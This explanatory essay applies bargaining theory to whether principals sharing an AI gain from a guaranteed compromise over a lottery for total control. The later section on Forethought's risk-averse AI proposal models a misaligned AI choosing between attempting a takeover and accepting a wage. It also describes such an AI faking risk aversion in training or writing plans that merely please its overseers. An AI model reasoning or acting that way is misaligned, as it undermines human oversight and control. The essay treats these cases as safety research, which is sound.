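# When a certain compromise beats a lottery over who controls a shared AI

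## What is being compared: a certain compromise and a random grant of control

Suppose Alice and Bob share one AI system and want different things from it. They could toss a coin and let the winner decide everything the AI does, or they could agree on a policy that gives each of them part of what they want. If the thing at stake divides well and neither of them likes gambling with it, both do better with the agreement, for much the same reason that people buy insurance. Companies that build a system together and states that compete to control one face the same choice. The choice isn't always easy, because some things, such as a national flag, can't be split in half the way a budget of computing time can.

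A principal is a person, group or state whose preferences the shared AI should serve. Alice and Bob, for example, are two principals. In a random dictatorship, a lottery picks one principal with fixed chances, say 50% each, and the AI then carries out that principal's favourite outcome in full. In a compromise, the AI carries out, for certain, an outcome that gives every principal part of what it wants, such as half a cake each.

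The cake example comes from *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), in which a robot shares a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them gets a utility (a number for how much a party values an outcome) of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from the whole. This utility is concave because the first half adds 20 and the second only 10. A party with concave utility is risk-averse, meaning that it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Expected utility is the average of a party's utilities over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so a fair coin toss for the whole cake is worth 15 to each. Half a cake for certain is worth 20 to each. Both parties therefore expect 5 more from the split, which gives it ex ante Pareto dominance over the coin toss: before any draw, every party expects at least as much utility from the split, and some party expects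 more.

### The straight line of lotteries

The general case can be shown on a graph with Alice's utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical. Each person's utility is set to 0 for the outcome in which the other dictates and 1 for the outcome in which they dictate themselves, so Alice's dictatorship is the point (1, 0) and Bob's is (0, 1). A lottery that makes Alice dictator with probability p, and Bob dictator otherwise, gives her an expected utility of p and him 1 − p. Expected utility is linear in probability, so ten more percentage points are worth 0.1 to Alice whether they raise her chance from 0% to 10% or from 90% to 100%. The lotteries therefore form the straight line between the two points, and the two utilities add up to 1 everywhere on it.

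The numbers assigned to the outcomes already include risk aversion, so it does not bend this line. If Alice is more risk-averse, she values half the cake more highly relative to the whole, which moves the point for the split outward on the graph and leaves the point for the coin flip where it was.

The utility possibility frontier, the outer edge of the graph, shows the best combinations of utilities that feasible outcomes can produce. On the new scale, half a cake is worth 20/30 to each, so the even split lies at (2/3, 2/3), well above the line.

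Suppose a compromise gives Alice a and Bob b. Both prefer it to the lottery when a is greater than p and b is greater than 1 − p, so p must fall between 1 − b and a. Such a p exists exactly when a + b is greater than 1, meaning the compromise lies above the line. For the even split, the range runs from 1/3 to 2/3. If Alice's chance of winning is 80%, she expects 24 on the original scale, so she prefers the lottery to half the cake and would need a bigger slice to accept a compromise.

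So a point above the line beats some lottery, and not necessarily the one on offer. A compromise at (0.9, 0.3) is above the line too, and Bob would still rather toss a fair coin. What the principals need is a frontier that bulges above the line all the way from corner to corner. Then, whatever the odds, some compromise on the frontier beats the lottery for both of them, provided each had a chance of winning in the first place. (The proof is short when the principals share a divisible stock of resources.)

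The two dictatorships set a separate zero and unit for Alice's scale and for Bob's. The sum of a and b only shows which side of the line a point is on, and does not compare Alice's happiness with Bob's.

The reasoning changes little with more principals. If every principal gets 0 when anyone else dictates, a compromise beats some lottery for all of them when their utilities from it add up to more than 1. Ten principals who each get 0.2 from a shared policy do twice as well as they would from an equal draw, which gives each of them 0.1. Each principal is also more likely to lose an equal draw as the number of principals grows. Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin (2021), in *Worst Case in Voting and Bargaining*, work out what a voter is guaranteed if everybody else votes against her. In that case, a simple random dictatorship gives her an even chance of her best and worst outcomes with two voters,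 and a two-thirds chance of her worst outcome with three.

### Before the draw and after it

All of this holds only before the draw. Once Alice has won the coin toss, she has a whole cake worth 30, and splitting it would leave her with 20, so she won't agree to split. Bob would still like half the cake, but that gives her no reason to share it. Economists call the view from before the draw "ex ante" and the view from after it "ex post". Ex post, neither possible result is wasteful, since any change that helps the loser hurts the winner. The lottery is wasteful only ex ante, because each of them gives up 5 units of expected utility by agreeing to it.

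The argument applies only to principals who do not yet know who would win control of the AI and who can bind themselves to the compromise before they find out. A party that already controls the AI, or feels sure that it soon will, can have moral or reputational reasons to share control, but ex ante Pareto dominance gives it no reason to do so.

The principals also have to agree about the odds. Critch and Russell devised their cake example to show what happens when they don't. The robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it turns out to be red and to Bob if it turns out to be green. Alice is 90% sure of red and Bob is 90% sure of green. Each therefore expects 27 from the bet and prefers it to the sure 20 from the split, even though their utilities are as concave as before. A random dictatorship with known, fixed chances rules this case out by definition, but a real contest for control of an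 AI is unlikely to have odds that everyone accepts.

### Where the comparison comes from

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) provides the formal setting. Two people can gain by cooperating in more than one way, and each gets a utility of zero if they fail to agree. Nash lets them bargain over lotteries as well as definite outcomes. If each bargain is plotted as a point showing the two people's utilities, the lotteries between any two bargains fill in the straight line between their points, so the feasible set is convex. Nash derives a single solution from a few conditions on what a reasonable bargain looks like. It is the point where the product of the two people's gains is largest.

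Nash notes that a "fair bargain" may itself be an agreement to let chance decide who gains. His rule selects a fair coin flip if failing to agree is as bad for each side as the other's dictatorship, and if no available option is better for both sides than a lottery over control. The product p × (1 − p), where p is one side's chance of control, is then largest at one half, where it equals 1/4. If the even split of the cake is also available, the product rises to 4/9, so the coin flip is no longer the solution.

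Later bargaining theorists turned the coin toss into a benchmark. De Clippel (2004), in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, builds on "midpoint domination", the requirement that a bargain give each party at least what it would get on average if each party had an equal chance of being dictator. (His dictators may not push anyone below what that person would get without an agreement.) He thinks random dictatorship needs amending only because it is inefficient, and he does not object to its fairness between equally strong parties. *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014) finds that Nash's solution and its best-known rival, which Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, both Pareto-dominate the coin toss ex ante. Karos and Rachmilevitch (2025), in *Axiomatic bargaining theory*, list midpoint domination among five "classical and uncontroversial"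 axioms. The axiom requires only "at least as much", though, and when the frontier is the straight line between the dictators' chosen outcomes, the coin toss itself satisfies it.

The application to AI goes back to Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013). The parties represent different value systems and race to control the first artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The winner can impose its values on everything within reach. Using a dispute over wild animals as his example, Tomasik draws the straight line for the possible odds of a winner-takes-all fight and a curve above it for the available compromises. He says the essay draws heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas and credits Shulman with the point that risk aversion encourages cooperation.

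Random dictatorship also appears in current work on training AI systems, partly because nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers already come close to using it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses and developers train the model towards the ones annotators prefer. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of a response, and that users ask the same mix of questions that annotators saw. Under these assumptions, the trained model has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as picking an annotator at random for each question and following that person's choice. If annotators also choose without error, and each has the same weight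 on every question, this procedure is a random dictatorship.

If control goes at random to one of two people, the average results at different odds form the line segment between their ideal points, and the best result for their joint welfare can lie off that segment. The loss in welfare is large when the best compromise resembles nobody's ideal. In the worst case, a random dictatorship reaches only a tiny fraction of the attainable welfare, but that requires rather contrived preferences, typically a small group that cares intensely about something and a large majority that mildly prefers the opposite. The loss was limited in the four sets of real choices examined, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems.

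The equivalence holds for choices between two responses. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves that with three or more, no method can implement a random dictatorship from pairwise comparisons alone, because they do not show how many people rank each response first. If half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pairwise vote is a tie. Every vote is also a tie if the halves rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, even though the first half now ranks B first instead of A.

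These models also differ from the coin toss that Alice and Bob were considering. If utilities simply add up across questions, it makes no difference on average whether the developer draws a new annotator for each question or one annotator permanently. But it matters a great deal to a risk-averse principal, because a thousand small draws give each principal close to a fixed share of the decisions, while a single draw settles who has permanent control.

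### Three conditions

Nash's lotteries guarantee that the frontier never falls below the line, but the principals need something other than lotteries to raise it above the line.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues require that any weighted average of two feasible outcomes also be feasible. They interpret their compromises as lotteries, time shares or divisions of a budget, and the same mathematics covers all three. A risk-averse principal would not treat them as equivalent, because half of the days or half of the money is guaranteed, while a lottery gives only a half chance of getting everything. Some decisions allow only the lottery. For example, if a lifetime post must go to one of two candidates, there is no certain compromise that could beat the lottery.

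The next condition is concavity, and Tomasik describes what happens without it. Suppose one AI wants only paperclips and another wants only staples, and each values an outcome in exact proportion to the number it gets. Neither cares whether it receives two thirds of all resources for certain or a two-thirds chance of everything, so neither gains from a compromise. An agent whose value grows with the square of the matter it controls would prefer the lottery, because half the matter gives it a quarter of the maximum value, while an even chance of all the matter gives it half on average. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare but offers no evidence. He adds that risk-neutral parties can still gain from compromise if they value different things, for instance if one mostly needs iron-rich planets and the other mostly needs stars. Concavity and mixing together are therefore enough to produce a good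 compromise, but they aren't always necessary.

The last condition is that no principal places a special value on total victory. Suppose that Alice and Bob like cake as much as before, but each would get an extra 15 from taking all of it and leaving the other with none. The whole cake is now worth 45 to each of them, so a coin toss for it is worth 22.5. The sure half is still worth 20, so both prefer the toss. Formally, this is another failure of concavity, because the second half of the cake now adds 25 while the first adds 20. But the cause is different, and it couldn't be discovered by learning how much they like cake.

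## Dividing a stock of resources: the case where the argument works

Computing time, money and land are easy to share because an AI can give any fraction of them to anyone. If the principals are also all risk-averse, some division is provably at least as good as the lottery for each of them. The proof uses only a weighted average and the definition of concavity.

### The proof

Divisions of a stock are mixable, meaning that any weighted average of two feasible outcomes is also feasible. For example, an even split is halfway between Alice having everything and Bob having everything, and the AI can carry it out.

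A principal's utility u is concave over these outcomes if, for any two outcomes x and y and any weight t between 0 and 1,

u(t·x + (1 − t)·y) ≥ t·u(x) + (1 − t)·u(y).

The left side is the utility of a blend of x and y that the AI carries out for certain, and the right side is the expected utility of a lottery that gives x with probability t and y otherwise. So a principal with concave utility likes the blend at least as much as the lottery.

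In a random dictatorship with n principals, each principal i wins with probability pᵢ and would then choose its favourite outcome xᵢ.

1. Average the favourites, weighting each by its chance in the lottery: m = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ. Because outcomes are mixable, m is feasible.
2. For every principal i, concavity gives uᵢ(m) ≥ p₁uᵢ(x₁) + p₂uᵢ(x₂) + … + pₙuᵢ(xₙ). This is Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906.
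3. The right-hand side is principal i's expected utility from the lottery, so nobody does worse under m.

Step 2 extends the definition from two outcomes to many by blending two at a time. If the chances are 50%, 30% and 20%, we blend the second and third favourites in the ratio 60 to 40, then blend the result half and half with the first. Each blend is at least as good as the lottery it replaces.

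Concavity has to hold over whole outcomes, including what the others get, which is why a special value on total victory can break it.

Ex ante Pareto dominance also requires that at least one principal gain. The two sides in step 2 are equal for a principal only if its utility is linear across all blends of the favourites that have a chance of winning; otherwise, the principal strictly gains. With a stock of resources, a principal therefore strictly gains if its chance of winning is neither 0 nor 1 and each further unit adds less utility than the one before. Nobody gains if every principal is risk-neutral or if they all have the same favourite.

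A lottery can also be worse than an alternative when people choose in turn. *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022) examines random serial dictatorship, in which people take turns in a random order, each picking their favourites from the options still open. Every order leads to an efficient result, but before the order is drawn, everyone may prefer a different lottery. Here too, no such alternative exists when everyone ranks the same outcome first.

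One attraction of m is that the principals can calculate it from just their favourites and the odds. They don't have to find out how risk-averse each of them is, only that nobody is risk-seeking.

The compromise can still work when Step 1 fails. *Truthful compromise and insurance on a sphere* (Chen and Wang, 2026) studies choices whose overall intensity is fixed, such as the weights in a public evaluation index that must have a variance of one. If the indicators are standardized and uncorrelated, the squares of the weights must add up to one. Suppose one participant wants all the weight on the first indicator and another wants it all on the second. Their average puts 0.5 on each, which isn't allowed because the squares add up to only 0.5. But the institution can scale both weights up to 0.707, which gives the index a correlation of 0.707 with each participant's ideal. A coin toss would give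 each participant a correlation of either 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5, so even a risk-neutral participant prefers the compromise.

If three ideals lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, their average is zero, so scaling it up doesn't help. A draw with equal odds then gives each participant a correlation of 1 with probability one third and −0.5 with probability two thirds, for an average of zero. An index built only from indicators that none of the three cares about has a correlation of zero with each ideal, and a risk-averse participant prefers that to the gamble. Chen and Wang also let the index vary at random among directions that none of the participants cares about, which keeps the public outcome uncertain without making any participant's own result uncertain.

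### How much a cautious party will give up

Suppose each party's utility is the square root of its share of the stock. Getting the whole stock gives a utility of 1 and getting none of it gives 0, so an even chance of either has an expected utility of 0.5. Getting half the stock for certain gives √0.5, or about 0.707, which is 41% more.

The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure share that a party values exactly as much as the lottery. Here it is 0.25, since √0.25 = 0.5. Each party would exchange an even chance of the whole stock for any guaranteed share above a quarter. Both parties therefore prefer any split strictly between 25/75 and 75/25 to the coin toss. The proof selects 50/50 but gives no reason why the parties should settle there rather than at 60/40, and each will push for a larger share.

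With this utility, a chance p of winning has a certainty equivalent of p². The table shows three parties with unequal chances, each receiving a share equal to its chance.

| Chance of winning, and size of share | Utility of the lottery | Utility of the share | Certainty equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.707 | 25% |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.548 | 9% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.447 | 4% |

The weakest party gains the most in proportion, with its utility more than doubling. The three certainty equivalents add up to only 38% of the stock, leaving 62% for the parties to bargain over. If there were ten parties with equal chances, each would accept any share above 1% in place of the lottery.

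Certainty equivalents also give a test that, unlike the proof, works even when some parties like risk. If each party cares only about its own share and always wants more, a sure split can leave every party at least as well off as the lottery would exactly when their certainty equivalents add up to no more than the whole stock. Risk-averse parties always meet this condition, because each one's certainty equivalent, as a share of the stock, is no larger than its chance of winning, and the chances add up to 100%.

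With square-root utility, the size of the stock makes no difference if the loser gets nothing, because doubling the stock raises the value of every share and every lottery by the same factor. It can matter a great deal with other concave utilities. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how growth driven by AI could change the incentives for conflict, uses logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of a party's resources is worth the same. Suppose two sides start with half a unit each. If the total grows by 50%, an even split gives each side about 0.6 of a doubling, and seizing 90% would add another 0.85. If the total grows a thousandfold, an even split gives each side about ten doublings, and seizing 90% would still add only 0.85, so fighting for the larger share looks much less worthwhile.

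The range of acceptable splits widens as the stock grows. Suppose the two sides toss a coin for everything except the half unit that the loser keeps. After 50% growth, neither side would accept less than about 47% of the total in place of the toss, so the split has to be nearly even. After thousandfold growth, each would accept a little over 2%. The essay concedes that people don't have logarithmic utility, since most would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about doubling a windfall of $100 million. That suggests returns diminish even faster. The essay also concedes that a desire for power over others remains a problem however much the stock grows.

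However, abundance helps a compromise only if the parties' wants keep levelling off, and whether real parties' wants do so is an empirical question. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with different values could still reach a very good future, points out that the very rich soon meet the wants that are quickly satisfied, then spend the rest of their money on whatever has the most slowly diminishing returns. Someone who wants galaxies just for the sake of owning them, for example, might value twice as many twice as much. Such a person's utility is strongly curved over the first small part of a huge stock but nearly linear over the rest, which is most of what is at stake in the lottery.

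### One cautious party can be enough

A compromise can beat the lottery even if only one party is risk-averse. Suppose one party's utility is the square root of its share, the other's is equal to its share, and the alternative is a fair coin toss for the whole stock. The first party needs at least 25% of the stock to give up the toss and the second needs at least 50%, which leaves a quarter of the stock to divide between them. Any split of the whole stock that gives the first party between 25% and 50% is therefore at least as good as the toss for both.

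The arrangement resembles insurance. The cautious party accepts less than its average winnings to escape the risk, and the linear party keeps the difference. How much less the cautious party should accept is a bargaining question, and two well-known kinds of solution give similar answers. Nash's rule, with a coin toss if the parties fail to agree, gives the square-root party about 37% of the stock. The solution that Karos and Rachmilevitch characterize first gives each player its midpoint (what it would expect from an equal draw) and then divides the remaining gains equally. If both utilities run from 0 to 1, the square-root party gets about 38% of the stock, and each side has a utility of 0.618 instead of 0.5.

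A guaranteed split can beat a coin toss for both parties even when one of them likes to gamble. If the second party's utility is the square of its share, it needs 70.7% of the stock to match the coin toss, since 0.707² = 0.5. The square-root party still needs only 25%, so both parties can accept any split that gives it between 25% and 29.3%. If the second party's utility is the cube of its share, it needs 79.4%. The two demands then add up to more than 104% of the stock, so no guaranteed split satisfies both. With a square-root party on the other side, a split acceptable to both exists only if the second party's exponent is no higher than about 2.4.

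These limits depend on the odds. If the square-root party has only a 15% chance of winning, a guaranteed 4% is worth 0.2 to it, more than the 0.15 it expects from the lottery. The cubed party's 96% is worth 0.885 to it, compared with 0.85 from the lottery, so both parties would take the deal.

Even at fair odds, the square-root party and the cubed party can both do better than a coin toss, provided they leave something to chance. Suppose the cubed party's probability of winning rises to 60%, but it must leave the other side 4% of the stock if it wins. The square-root party then expects 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.52, and the cubed party expects 0.6 × 0.96³, or about 0.53. Both exceed the 0.5 they would expect from a coin toss. This isn't a compromise in the strict sense, since chance still decides who gets nearly everything. It helps both parties because the risk-seeking party loses little by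 giving up a small share when it wins, while the cautious party values that share highly when it loses.

### When everyone would rather gamble

If every party is risk-seeking, Jensen's inequality reverses and the lottery beats the certain compromise. *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes* (Lauzier, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of n strictly risk-seeking people who own equal parts of a fixed sum. They are all better off if they roll a fair n-sided die and let the winner take the whole sum.

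A lottery can also replace an unequal split. It gives each party a chance of winning the whole stock equal to that party's share in the split. Each party's average winnings equal the share it gave up, but it gets either everything or nothing, which is the widest possible spread, so every risk-seeker prefers the lottery. This reverses the proof for risk-averse parties, which replaced a lottery with a split that had the same averages.

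Lauzier and colleagues prove that among strictly risk-seeking parties only winner-take-all allocations can be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other allocation is better for someone and worse for no one. If the size of the stock is known, every winner-take-all allocation is optimal, whatever each party's chance of winning. Random dictatorship over a fixed stock is therefore Pareto optimal, and any division that one party would prefer to it leaves another party worse off.

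The theorem requires a randomizing device, which is easy to get, and a floor below which no party can fall. Without the floor, there would be no best allocation, because risk-seekers would always want to bet against each other again.

Lauzier and colleagues find that in any optimal arrangement for a mixed group, the strictly risk-seeking members gamble with one another for whatever part of the stock goes to them, while the strictly risk-averse members take amounts that rise and fall together. In one of their examples, the stock is 2 units and a planner gives each risk-averse member's utility twice the weight of a risk-seeking member's. The planner does best by dividing 1.5 units equally among the risk-averse members and letting one risk-seeking member win the other 0.5. When the weights favor the risk-seeking members and the size of the stock is uncertain, the risk-averse members also gamble,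 as a group. They share the whole stock if it turns out to be small, and a single risk-seeking member takes it all if it turns out to be large.

So a few risk-seeking principals needn't force everyone into a lottery. The AI could divide most of its capacity into guaranteed shares and allocate the rest by lottery among the principals who like risk, although this depends on how much bargaining weight those principals have.

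All of this assumes that parties maximize expected utility. Many people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, and a standard explanation is that they give small probabilities too much weight. Lauzier and colleagues study a group of identical agents who do this, and who are risk-averse about most gambles but like long shots. Some winner-take-all allocations are optimal even for them. Under some specific assumptions, though, gambling is optimal only when the stock is small, and proportional shares do better when it is large. This gives some support for compromise when a shared AI has a lot to distribute, but they describe these as first results for cases that current techniques can't fully handle.

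### Parties who want different things

So far everybody has wanted the same stuff. If they want different things, they can gain from a deal without being risk-averse at all.

Suppose the shared AI controls a block of computing time and a tract of land. Alice puts 80% of her value on the computing time and 20% on the land, Bob does the reverse, and both have linear utilities. A coin toss for everything is worth 0.5 to each. The average of their favourite outcomes, which gives each of them half the computing time and half the land, is also worth 0.5 to each. *On the allocation of multiple divisible assets to players with different utilities* (2014) proves that, for any number of assets and players with linear utilities, averaging the players' favourite allocations gives each player exactly the expected value of an equal-chance lottery over who gets everything. But if Alice takes all the computing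 time and Bob takes all the land, each gets 0.8.

The weighted average in the proof is therefore only a safe minimum. When the parties all want one uniform stock, they can't improve on it, because any extra for one has to come from another. Similarly, if Alice and Bob both put 80% on computing time, their utilities add up to exactly 1 under every complete division, so no division beats the coin toss for both. When the parties value parts of the stock differently, they can do much better by dividing it according to who wants what.

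Forethought gives an example on a larger scale. Most people in a future society have fairly common-sense ethical views, and an ordinary utopia would give them nearly everything they value. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing in the universe as possible. The majority turns the Milky Way into its utopia, and the utilitarians turn all the other reachable galaxies into theirs. Each group then gets a future close to the best it can imagine. A lottery with even odds would give each group half of that on average, and the smaller group might have to accept much worse odds.

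This arrangement is a partition, in which each party controls its own part of the resources. It draws on both sources of gain. The common-sense group has little use for a second galaxy, an extreme case of diminishing returns. Even if the utilitarians value resources linearly, one galaxy out of an enormous number hardly matters to them. If the first group also cares specifically about our own galaxy, that is a true difference in wants, like Alice's and Bob's. Forethought lists other such differences, including a preference for habitable planets over beautiful scenery, more or less patience, and attitudes to risks that nobody can remove, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

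The alternative to a partition is a hybrid policy, a single policy for all the resources designed to satisfy several parties at once. Tomasik describes the same choice for factions about to colonize space. They could allot each faction its own region, or agree on a mixed "compromise payload" and send it everywhere. He notes that the second plan removes the temptation to grab more than one's region. Forethought gives the example of a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, built jointly by people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom. If the two aims barely interfere, each side gets nearly as much of what it values as it would from controlling the whole stock, and more than it would from controlling half.

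Forethought doubts that this happens often between views that are linear in resources and give the distant future full weight. Someone with such a view wants the most value from every unit, and the best use of a unit is probably something very specific. If two views have different specific targets, a single use is unlikely to come close to both. Similar values can even make a bargain harder. Two people who agree that worship matters most, but disagree about which god to worship, have no joint activity to agree on, while either could probably strike a good bargain with someone who mostly cares about the environment.

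This is a judgement about which futures are possible, and it could be wrong in particular cases. For example, bliss and wisdom might be more compatible than anyone expects. The limit on the gain is more certain. In Forethought's follow-up piece, *Moral public goods are a big deal*, two linear parties with equal resources can each get at most about twice as much from a perfect hybrid as they would have alone. The gain over a coin toss has the same limit, because a party that expects 0.5 from the toss can't get more than 1. A hundredfold gain would require one use of resources that is nearly ideal for a hundred value systems.

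The follow-up describes how to exceed the ceiling when many parties all care a little about the same thing. For example, a million people might each own a galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with something everybody values, such as flourishing civilizations. Each person values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the shared good and doesn't care about anyone else's simulations. Acting separately, they all choose the simulations. If they all agree to produce the shared good instead, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold gain.

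For a party that values galaxies linearly, a random dictatorship over all million galaxies is no better than leaving everyone alone, because a one-in-a-million chance of a million galaxies is worth one galaxy. The shared good therefore beats the lottery by the same factor of a thousand, even if no one is risk-averse. This advantage depends on the number of people, and with fewer than a thousand they would all prefer the lottery.

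Forethought sees free-riding as the main obstacle. Each owner would like the others to produce the shared good while keeping their own galaxy for simulations, which Forethought found surprisingly hard to prevent with voluntary contracts. Principals who settle a single AI's policy in advance are in a better position because none has a private galaxy to hold back. They could still free-ride during the negotiations by claiming that they don't care about the shared good and asking for simulations instead.

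## Training AIs to be risk-averse, and how risk-averse people are

A guaranteed share beats a lottery for total control only if enough of the parties dislike risk. A company may be able to choose its own AI's attitude to risk, though nobody can choose a rival's. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that companies train AIs to treat money, computing power and other resources as having diminishing returns. Here the AI is itself a party with its own aims. It may turn out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and it may try to take control of everything. Its choice is then between rebelling, which is the lottery, and accepting a wage for good behaviour, which is the compromise.

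### How large the wage must be

Suppose a misaligned AI wants only paperclips, values them in proportion to their number, and can turn any resources into paperclips at a fixed rate. It believes that rebelling would give it a 50% chance of controlling everything and a 50% chance of ending up with nothing. To keep it loyal, humans would have to offer it more than half of everything. Honoring that offer would be ruinous and would leave the AI well placed to seize the rest, and the AI might not believe the offer.

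Forethought recommends aiming to give an AI the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. This is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), under which a party makes the same choices between gambles however rich it already is. The first $100 brings the AI's utility to 0.63, and $500 brings it to 0.993. Even the whole universe can't bring it above 1, so a 50% chance of the universe has an expected utility of at most 0.5.

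Now suppose the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that humans will pay it x dollars if it cooperates. It prefers to cooperate when

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

Rearranging gives e^(−0.01x) < 0.01/0.51, or 1/51, so x must be greater than 100 × ln 51, which is $393.18. Forethought rounds this up to about $394. That is the present value of all the AI's future pay, which comes to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts the future at 10% a year.

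An AI can be far less cautious than this and still be affordable. Replacing 0.01 with 0.000001 in the formula makes the AI almost indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001. It then needs a payment 10,000 times larger, about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Forethought expects a day of work from a very capable AI to be worth much more than that.

Most of the $394 compensates for the AI's doubt that it will be paid. In general, if the AI thinks it would be paid with probability P and that a rebellion would succeed with probability S, the offer must exceed (1/α) × ln(P/(P − S)), where α is the number in the exponent. S is 50% throughout the table.

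| AI's confidence that humans will pay | Payment needed, α = 0.01 | Payment needed, α = 0.000001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50.1% | $622 | $6.22 million |
| 51% | $393 | $3.93 million |
| 60% | $179 | $1.79 million |
| 90% | $81 | $811,000 |
| 100% | $69 | $693,000 |

At 50% or below, no payment is enough. The main limit Forethought acknowledges is that an AI will rebel if it is more confident of winning than of being paid, and an extremely powerful AI may well be that confident. Forethought hopes to strike deals with earlier, less confident AIs, paying them to reveal their true goals and help make their successors safe.

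Making the AI even more risk-averse doesn't solve this, and it makes the AI more willing to steal small amounts when it is likely to succeed. With α = 0.01, the AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 99% chance of stealing $10. With α = 1, it would try to steal the $10, because it values $10 almost as much as $394.

CARA is also convenient for training because a trainer can identify the right choice without knowing how much wealth the AI believes it has. Forethought suggests two new training methods. In the first, developers offer the AI choices between real lotteries with small prizes, reward the choices that fit the formula, and let the AI spend its winnings. In the second, they pay the AI during its ordinary training and set each payment so that the AI's utility from money rises linearly with the reward it earns. The AI then maximizes its expected utility by maximizing its average reward,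 so training it to perform well also trains it to be risk-averse.

### Objections to the proposal

Some critics doubt that developers should want cautious AIs. A bold AI might attempt a takeover early and fail, giving the world clear evidence of the danger, while a cautious one might collect its wages until it was almost certain to win. Defenders of the proposal reply that a bold AI would rebel only if it had a real chance of success, and that people might dismiss the evidence anyway. They would rather look for evidence by giving the AI $100, telling it to donate the money to a particular charity, promising not to punish it, and seeing whether it buys something else.

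Work that nobody can yet check raises a harder problem. Suppose humans ask the AI for a plan to make its successors safe, and pay only if they like the plan. The AI then has an incentive to write a plan they will like, whether or not it would work, and higher pay strengthens that incentive. The defenders would pay the basic wage for any plan, provided the AI does nothing suspicious, and add a bonus once people can judge the work. With payment five years away and the AI's trust still at 51%, Forethought estimates that the offer would need to be about $633. This seems a fair answer as long as the AI expects its employers to be around, and still willing to pay, in five years.

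Critics also argue that an AI with savings would come to see its developer as a threat, because the developer could take the savings away by accident or on purpose. Defenders answer that at every moment the AI mainly wants its next few hundred dollars, which it will probably receive before anything goes wrong. The formula gives the critics some support. For an AI with $1,000, losing it all would reduce its utility about 22,000 times as much as any fortune could increase it. Its decision would depend mostly on whether it was more likely to lose its savings by staying or by escaping. The AI could still choose to stay, since it might well lose everything in a failed escape, but small wages would no longer be the main reason.

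Forethought gives an example of equally steep risk aversion in an AI that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones. The AI would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare. An AI that cared only about human welfare might even try to wipe out humanity to rule out a tiny risk of something worse.

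The most important uncertainty is whether an AI that learned risk aversion from small gambles would still be risk-averse when it had a real chance to take over the world. A scheming AI could also fake risk aversion during training. Forethought thinks there is some hope because a broad range of preferences would suffice, as the AI only has to prefer a likely wage to a less likely takeover. It suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000, though it concedes that this is still very far from a real chance at world domination.

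### What language models do with gambles

Current models are mostly somewhat risk-averse, but in a very different way from the proposed formula. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, gave models hypothetical choices between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds. The gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. Each model faced 41 different sure amounts, 50 times each. The risk premium is how far below the gamble's average the sure amount can fall before the model switches to the gamble.

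The last three rows of the table are calculations for comparison. The rows for square-root and logarithmic utility assume the party has no other wealth.

| Model or utility function | Risk premium at $10 | Risk premium at $10 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
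| Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |
| Square-root utility | 7% | 7% |
| Logarithmic utility | 13% | 13% |
| CARA with α = 0.01 | 1% | 50% |

With $10 million at stake, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are about as cautious as a party with logarithmic utility. Forethought wants an AI that would be almost indifferent to risk with $10 at stake, but with $10 million at stake would rather take a guaranteed $70 more than the gamble's worst result than gamble. An untrained model's mild caution therefore can't replace the proposed training.

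It is also unclear whether the models have an attitude to risk in the usual sense. Mikaelson and colleagues also offered them a gamble that paid either 20 tokens or nothing, where the tokens stood for no real good. GPT-4.1 valued it at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. They suspect that newer models increasingly just calculate the average and choose the larger number. They also warn that answers to such questions may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own.

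Some models were more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. Kimi K3 valued the token gamble at 9.60 for itself and 7.76 for a human, and Claude Opus 5 valued it at 9.10 and 7.98. Four of the nine models did not clearly distinguish between recipients. A shared AI that assumes its principals are cautious will choose compromises for them more often, so developers would need to check whether the principals are cautious.

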